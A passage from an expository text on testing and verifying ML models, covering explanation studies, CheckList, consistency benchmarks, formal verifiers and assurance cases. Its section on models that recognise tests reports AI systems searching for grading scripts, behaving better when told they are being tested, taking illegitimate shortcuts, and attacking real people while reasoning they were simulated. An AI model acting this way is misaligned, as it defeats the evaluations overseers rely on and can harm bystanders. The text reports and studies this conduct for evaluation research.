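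An earlier analysis of the same experiment averaged the difference between heatmap and trigger over all pixels, and almost every method scored worse than a blank map. That comparison is too harsh. The trigger covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A heatmap with a value of 0.5 on the whole trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.087, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger immediately. Correlation is a fairer measure, because this heatmap's correlation with the trigger's location is 1. The edge detector is also a better baseline than the blank map, because a method that hardly beats it adds little to what a person can see in the photograph.

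The test was easier than real debugging in one respect, because every image contained the trigger. An engineer whose test set lacked the trigger would have had no such images to explain. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that build trigger-like images from scratch. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best tools, people did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but with no tool did they pick correctly more than half of the time. Networks tend to learn trojans strongly, so real faults may be harder to find than these.

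### Whether people notice when a model is wrong

People may not learn what a model is doing even from an explanation that highlights the right part of the input. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch with varying precision. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 more.

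| Overlap of heatmap with the true stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right, and many of the others stayed near chance. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group did hardly better than guessing. The task was deliberately abstract, and a radiologist looking at a hand would have more knowledge to use. Baer and colleagues also had no group without heatmaps, so they could not measure how much heatmaps helped.

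Heatmaps have not clearly helped doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of an explanation, 31% got worse or were otherwise incorrect. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts were right 81.7% of the time with heatmaps and 75% without, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

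An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and could switch after seeing an AI's suggestion with an explanation. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Those with experience were better at telling the two apart, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% of the time when it was wrong.

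Professional experience may not give the same protection. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that ten clinicians followed an AI's predictions 86% of the time on average, even when it was wrong, and that the more experienced clinicians followed them more often. This trend is weak evidence with only ten people, and the cases the AI got wrong also seemed to be the hardest.

Three other studies tested explanations in words, which may affect people differently from a list of weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study, people's accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation. *Critical or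 Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

### What finding a fault shows, and what finding none shows

An explanation that suggests a fault gives the engineer something to test. If LIME highlights snow, she can add snow to pictures of huskies and count how many the model then classifies as wolves, a test like the one Adebayo and colleagues used for their spurious score. If it misclassifies most of them, the fault is real, even if the explanation was poor in other ways, and that fault alone can be reason enough not to deploy the model.

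If the explanations look fine, the conclusion depends on how likely the reader was to notice a fault. Suppose a model has a serious fault with probability $p$, a reader reports one with probability $d$ if it is there, and she raises a false alarm about a sound model with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{none reported})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The table shows what a reader's report is worth if one model in five has a fault.

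| Detects a real fault ($d$) | False alarm ($q$) | Chance of a fault if she reports one | Chance of a fault if she reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the first reader reports no fault, that is good evidence that the model doesn't have one. The same report from the second reader lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%, and the third reader's report is worthless whether or not it mentions a fault. An engineer might perform like the first reader when the problem is a snowy background, but like the second or third when it is an unexpected blur.

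She could estimate $d$ by planting faults in copies of the model and asking colleagues to find them, but the result would apply only to faults like the ones she had planted. Repairing one fault also doesn't rule out others. Without the headers in the newsgroup posts, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often. Even the version that Ribeiro and colleagues had cleaned by hand was much less accurate on web pages than on held-out posts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between web pages and newsgroup posts, but they learned its size only by running the classifier on the pages.

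## Testing behaviour across many inputs and properties

An engineer can look for such failures directly by writing down what the model should do, running it on many inputs and counting how often it fails. Software engineers call this behavioural testing. Like LIME, it needs only the ability to query the model. It produces a failure rate for a stated requirement, which is much closer to what engineers need for verification than LIME's list of feature weights.

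All three inventors of LIME later worked on CheckList, a method of this kind for models that process text (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*).

### A grid of abilities and tests

CheckList arranges tests in a grid. Each row is an ability that most text models need, such as understanding negation, coping with typos, recognising names or following the order of events. Each column is one of three kinds of test.

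| Kind of test | Requirement | Example for a sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | the right answer on simple cases | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | the same answer after a change that should not matter | naming a different city in a tweet leaves its sentiment alone |
| Directional expectation | a change in the output in a known direction | adding "You are lame." does not make a tweet more positive |

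The tester writes tests for each cell where they make sense. To produce many cases, she writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and lists words for each blank. With ten entries per blank, the template produces 1,000 sentences. The variety is useful because a model may handle "I didn't love the food" but fail on "I can't say I love the food".

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment-analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold. They also tested RoBERTa, a research model that had reached 94.8% accuracy on film reviews. The table gives the failure rates.

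| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences with a clear sentiment | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Changing a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |

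These systems are long out of date, and the published tests were those with high failure rates, so the figures do not describe average performance even in 2019. They do show that a model with high accuracy can still fail often on a particular kind of input. BERT, another research model, correctly classified 91.5% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the sentences like the one in the last row. Presumably many of the reviews had other words that made their sentiment clear.

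A failure can also come from a mismatch between the test and the model. RoBERTa failed on 81.8% of neutral test sentences, such as "The company is Australian", largely because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

LIME could show how "not" and "poor" contributed to one wrong answer from Google's service, but not that the service got more than half of such sentences wrong. An engineer needs that failure rate to decide whether to use the service.

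Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find faults. The team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for negation, spent about five hours using CheckList. They planned about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many faults they had not known about. In a second study, 18 people experienced with text models had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The table gives averages for three groups of six.

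| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Abilities tested | Faults of at least medium severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in faults found came from the list of abilities, which takes a few minutes to read. The participants rated severity themselves, but a newcomer who rated the same faults gave nearly identical totals. Unlike the experiment with huskies and wolves, this one included a group that worked without the method. No group used LIME, however, so the experiment does not show whether LIME or this method finds more faults.

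### Combinations of features

A test that changes one feature at a time misses interactions between features, as does an explanation that gives each feature a single weight. For example, if a pedestrian detector fails only when the person is both running and carrying a bag, testing each condition separately will not reveal the failure.

Suppose a tester describes each scene with ten on/off features. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible scenes. The ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both on, both off, and one or the other on), which makes 180 settings to cover. Six scenes are enough:

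| Scene | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every feature is off in scene 1, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each feature is on in three of the other five scenes, and no two features share the same three. Any two sets of three scenes out of five must overlap, so every pair is on together in at least one scene. Because the sets differ, each feature in a pair is also on in some scene where the other is off.

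There are ten ways to choose three scenes from five, so this design holds exactly ten features. With eight inputs, each feature can be on in a different set of four of the last seven inputs, which allows 35 features. Eight altered copies of a review with 35 distinct words could therefore cover every pair of those words.

Tests that cover every pair of features can still miss combinations of three. Three on/off features have eight settings, so six scenes must miss at least two settings of every trio. In the table, A and B are never both on while C is off, so a detector that failed only in that case would pass all six tests. Twelve well-chosen scenes can cover all eight settings of every trio among ten features, 960 settings in total. With only ten features, a tester could even run all 1,024 possible scenes, about a fifth of the number of copies LIME makes by default. Deciding on the right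 output for each scene is usually the harder part.

A small design also provides weak evidence about each pair. Only scene 4 has both A and J on, so if the model failed on that pair half of the time, a single run would miss the fault half of the time. If scene 4 did produce a failure, the tester would have to switch off its six active features in turn to find the cause. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant, and leaving them out can increase the number of inputs needed.

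LIME's random copies of a ten-feature input would almost certainly include all 180 settings too. But LIME averages the outputs into ten weights, so it can give the AND and OR models the same explanation. A tester instead compares each output with the requirement.

### Subgroups and worst cases

An overall failure rate is an average of the rates in different groups of inputs. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the tests and has a failure rate $e_g$, then

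$$\text{overall rate}=\sum_g p_g\,e_g,\qquad \text{worst-group rate}=\max_g e_g$$

A model can perform very badly on a small group of inputs with little effect on its average, as happened with partly hidden pedestrians in Borg and colleagues' braking system. Reporting the result for the worst group alongside the average solves this problem if the tester has defined the right groups.

In one CheckList example, the obvious groups are not enough. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. They varied the profession and whether the right answer was the man or the woman. The table gives failure rates.

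| Profession | Right answer is the woman | Right answer is the man |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

If the four cases are equally common, the overall error rate is 39%. Splitting the results by gender gives 47% when the right answer is a woman and 32% when it is a man, and splitting by profession gives 46% for doctors and 32% for secretaries. Neither split shows that the model fails nearly nine times in ten when the doctor is a woman. The error depends on the combination of gender and profession, so a tester has to split the results by both at once.

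Dividing test cases into finer groups leaves fewer cases in each. If 100,000 test cases are spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations of ten binary features, each combination gets about 98, and results for some combinations will look bad by chance. A tester can treat a bad result in a small group as a reason to collect more cases from that group.

Another option is to search for the inputs on which the model performs worst. Khadka and colleagues' method for finding the smallest change that flips a prediction can do this, because the model has failed if a change that should not matter flips its prediction. Searches can find faults that no sensible grouping of inputs would include, such as the planted rule that made a model classify wallets with a green star as orangutans. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that CheckList is not directly suited to worst-case security problems of this kind.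 However, a model may still have faults that a search did not find.

### Getting the right answer every time

Recent models pass most simple tests, so researchers now also measure whether they pass every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family test the same skill but differ slightly in names, wording or layout, much like the cases from a CheckList template.

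Each model answered every question six times. If it got question $j$ right $c_j$ times, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

The last three columns of the table use a stricter score, the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six for each question are all correct, for all four questions. A question with six correct answers contributes a factor of 1, one with five contributes 1/3, one with four 1/15, and one with fewer 0. A single mistake in the 24 answers therefore cuts a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

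| Model | Single tries | Whole families | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
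| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

The first five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable because a family requires 16 right answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try rate would imply a family score of about 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors fell mostly on the same few questions.

Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from those it got wrong only sometimes. An engineer can find the first kind with a single test and perhaps keep such inputs away from the model in deployment. But if a model gets a question right five times in six, a single test will miss the problem 83% of the time.

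A correct answer to one question also did not reliably predict correct answers to closely related ones. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three questions wrong in only 11 of 324. Someone who saw a correct answer to one of those three, even with a perfectly faithful explanation, would have had little reason to expect a failure on the fourth.

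Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so most models were not tested on questions chosen because they had got them wrong.

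Test results also depend on the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its score on mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. An engineer who plans to deploy the model with reduced reasoning therefore has to test it at that setting.

### Who supplies the right answers

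Someone has to decide what the model should do in each test, and this is difficult even for easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 families and dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people solved the original question. They then audited the other 251 and discarded 115 (46%) because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task. Without the audit, some correct answers would have been counted as failures.

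Invariance and directional tests reduce the work of labelling test inputs. A tester can take thousands of unlabelled tweets, change the city in each one and count how often the predicted sentiment changes, without knowing the correct sentiment. The tester must still judge whether the change should matter. Replacing San Jose with Denver should not affect predicted sentiment, but it could rightly change a house-price estimate.

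Tests of this kind also need some labelled cases beside them. A model that called every tweet neutral would pass every invariance test. It would also pass the test that adds "You are lame." to a tweet, because its output would never become more positive. It would fail the minimum functionality tests, which check predictions against labels.

Interpreting explanations also requires such judgements. A student who objects to a wolf classifier because LIME highlights snow is applying a rule that the background should not affect the answer. Writing the rule down as a test takes more effort, but other people can then dispute it, and an engineer can check it on every photograph she has.

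### Faults that nobody thought to test

Tests cover only the requirements that someone has thought of. The commercial sentiment services all passed CheckList's simplest fairness test by classifying sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that passing such a simple test does not show that the services are fair. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models would continue an act of sabotage already under way. One model never did and another did so 7% of the time, but AISI likewise advised reading the results cautiously, partly because the tests covered only some kinds of bad behaviour.

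No list of tests can remove this limit, but more testers help because people think of different things. The participants who had CheckList's list of abilities collectively reinvented almost all of the researchers' own minimum functionality tests for duplicate questions and added some that the researchers had not considered. Microsoft's team thought of hashtags such as "#IHateYou", which express sentiment in words joined together. A test can also be reused on every later version of a model and on other companies' models.

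Outsiders can also examine the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and use, and with audits by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring can catch a fault that no one predicted, but only after the model has produced it. Monitoring may also become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

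An odd explanation, such as one that highlights the snow behind the wolves, can also suggest a test that was not on the list.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. Even a simple model can break this assumption. The classifiers built to fool LIME used race or sex on real records and a harmless feature on artificial copies. Recent language models can recognise a test without being built to do so. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described models that searched for the grading script during a test and reasoned about what the grader wanted. The rate of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.

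A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" for recognising a test and "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined records of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the records, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema objects, neither figure shows how much behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

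Evaluation invariance can be tested like CheckList's other invariances, by adding a line that should not change the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a model look much safer in a test than it is.

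Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially. A false description moved the score in the opposite direction from a true one. These results may not conflict with peralice's, because the sentence peralice added also stated what the benchmark measured.

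Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

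Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Developers can compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the difference. Evaluators can also try to suppress the model's recognition of the test. Hobbhahn reported that removing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour, which suggests that ordinary tests had been too favourable to those models.

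If a model behaves the same with and without an added sentence in the prompt, its behaviour may not depend on whether it is being tested, or it may have treated both prompts as possible tests. This comparison alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The model's written reasoning does not always mention that a prompt might be a test, so Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

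## Proofs, statistical bounds and assurance cases

A test result covers only the inputs tested. To support a claim about a whole domain, an engineer can prove it mathematically, or test a random sample of inputs and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. An assurance case combines such results with other evidence in one written argument.

### Proving a property of a network

A formal verifier takes a network $f$, a domain $D$ of inputs and a required property $\varphi$, and tries to prove

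$$\forall x\in D:\ \varphi\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)$$

which means that the property holds for every input in the domain. In practice, $D$ usually sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and $\varphi$ is a set of inequalities on the outputs. The verifier finds a proof, finds an input that violates the property (a counterexample), or runs out of time. Kumar's solver did this for a model made of trees.

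Many neural networks use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider the small network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the specification requires that $y$ never exceeds 1. When each input is exactly 0 or 1, this network computes XOR.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both ReLUs to return 1 at once, which is impossible because $x_1$ would have to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$.

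Splitting the domain into two cases removes the problem. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second ReLU returns zero and $y=x_1-x_2$. If $x_1<x_2$, the first ReLU returns zero and $y=x_2-x_1$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, and together they cover every input, so the property holds everywhere. If the specification had required $y\le 0.9$, the verifier could have returned $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ as a counterexample.

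Each further ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have about $2\times10^{90}$. Verifiers avoid most of this work by using straight lines as bounds. For $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU$(z)$ is never above the line $(z+1)/2$. With $z=x_1-x_2$, this gives

$$y\le\frac{z+1}{2}+\frac{-z+1}{2}=1$$

and proves the property without any splitting. The $z$ terms cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, keep track of the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same difference. In deeper networks the lines become looser from layer to layer, so verifiers still split the problem where the bounds are not tight enough.

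If LIME explained this network's output at the centre of the domain, using numerical columns and perturbed copies spread evenly around that point, it would give both inputs a weight of zero. Those weights would not show the limit on $y$.

### What the verification tools can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

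*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the same tool won again in 2026 and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Comparing the two totals does not measure progress because the problem sets differed. The table shows some of the winner's 2026 results.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
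|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

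The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table but failed on some of the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and these operations are harder to bound. The people who set the transformer problems had also removed those that a basic method could prove, so the winner's 61.5% does not represent its performance on typical images.

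The kind of property matters too. For the safety certificates, a proof covers every state that the controlled system can be in, within stated limits. For the image classifiers, most proofs cover only small changes to one image. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives the usual definition of this property, called local robustness:

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\delta\ \Rightarrow\ N(x)=N(x_0)$$

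Here $N(x)$ is the class the network assigns to image $x$, $x_0$ is the original image, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed. In the transformer problems, each pixel could change by up to 1/255, which is hardly visible.

A proof of local robustness is exact, while LIME is approximate, but both describe the model only near a single input. A second photograph of the same street, taken a moment later, would almost certainly fall outside the region the proof covers. A model can also be locally robust around an input it misclassifies, just as it can pass CheckList's invariance tests with wrong predictions.

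A claimed proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In a competition among 13 verification tools, ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. It received full marks because the rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Those 200 answers may all be right, but the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong. The 13 tools produced 1,135 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples in total, 955 of them from one tool whose author blamed a late bug for its invalid counterexamples. The winner produced one, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, produced none.

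Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. For 2026 the organisers standardised the software that checks counterexamples, which makes the results repeatable but does not show whether they would hold on other hardware. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

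### Why "recognises a pedestrian" is hard to state

Any verification needs a requirement that someone can check. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, calls such a requirement an "actionable specification" and argues that perception tasks lack one. For example, an engineer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs but no specification of what counts as a hummingbird.

A pedestrian detector has the same problem. Its domain would have to include every image of a person in a raincoat or half hidden by a hedge, and exclude every image of a coat on a fence. Nobody knows how to write that domain as limits on pixel values, and a program that could decide whether an image belonged to it would already be a pedestrian detector.

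Aircraft collision avoidance, by contrast, is a task that engineers know how to automate without machine learning, so they can state which advice is acceptable in which situations. Goodloe recommends concentrating on such applications until researchers find a way to derive specifications from data.

One way to avoid this difficulty is to describe images by how a program generates them. In another set of competition problems, a generator network produces road images from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. Of 21 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples for 12. The property is precise because the domain has only five dimensions, but the proofs cover only images the generator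 can make, and someone would still have to show that a real camera produces similar ones.

### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees because formal verification does not scale to modern networks. They doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, since failures are so easy to find. The quantity to bound is the probability of failure on a random input:

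$$p=\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}_{[N(x)\neq f(x)]}\,O(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the right answer and $O(x)$, the operational profile, is the probability that input $x$ will occur in use. A failure on a common input adds more to $p$ than a failure on a rare one.

If a component fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1\%$ and $n=3{,}000$, this is just under 5%. So if a component passes 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method. A component with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. In general, the limit after $n$ tests without a failure is roughly $3/n$. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%.

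The calculation works for a black box of any size, but it requires many tests when failures must be very rare. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. For one in a billion, it takes about three billion, which would last 95 years at one test per second.

The limit applies only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Used on its own, Borg and colleagues' detector missed 2.1% of pedestrians overall but 16% of those partly hidden. If one in five pedestrians on a real road were partly hidden, instead of about one in 200, the overall miss rate would rise to about 4.8% with no change in the detector. The condition also fails when a language model can tell test inputs from real ones.

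The tests must also be independent. Three thousand frames from one video last less than two minutes and mostly show the same scene. If the frames formed 100 groups, and the frames in each group always passed or failed together, they would count as only 100 tests, and the limit would be 3%. Guidance from the University of York also requires the test inputs to be separate from the training data. An engineer who repairs failures found with a test set needs a new sample to measure the repaired component.

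Sampling can also make local proofs more useful. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier also proved that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to two parts in 255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6%. Each proof covers one image, but the results together support an estimate for new images from the same source. With 95% confidence, between 65% and 67% of those would have a correct answer and a proof of this kind.

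### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Neither a proof, which depends on the specification, nor a statistical bound, which depends on the operational profile, covers everything that matters for a safety decision. An assurance case sets out how such evidence supports the overall claim and which assumptions it needs. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence.

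York's AMLAS guidance describes how to build this argument for a learned component. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, the guidance lists the evidence to produce and provides an argument pattern with blanks for the system's details.

For Borg and colleagues' braking system, part of such an argument might be that the car is acceptably safe on the defined roads if the detector meets its numerical requirements and the filter rejects unfamiliar images. The simulator results support the claim that the detector meets its requirements. Anyone who wanted to put the detector in a real car would also have to claim that simulated images resemble those from a real camera. More simulated tests could not support that claim, and writing it down makes it easy to see that evidence is missing.

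An assurance case does not produce a number, and its diagram can look neat even when the argument is weak. The people who write it usually want to deploy the system, so independent reviewers have to look for missing claims. Jia and colleagues found that AMLAS and similar guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration set good objectives but give too little detail on how to meet them.

### Proving the rest of the system safe

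An engineer who cannot verify a network may still be able to verify the system around it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a study by researchers at NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, divide the system into two parts. $M_1$ contains the conventional components and $M_2$ contains the camera and the network. They then use a standard rule of logic:

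$$\frac{\langle A,\,M_1,\,P\rangle\qquad\langle\text{true},\,M_2,\,A\rangle}{\langle\text{true},\,M_1\parallel M_2,\,P\rangle}$$

If $M_1$ keeps the safety property $P$ whenever an assumption $A$ holds, and $M_2$ always satisfies $A$, then the whole system keeps $P$.

The example is an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

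Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network out of the model and allowed its estimates to take any value, however wrong. The simplest version used three ranges for position and three for angle, giving nine possible estimates. A program searched for every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The assumption $A$ rules out only those sequences.

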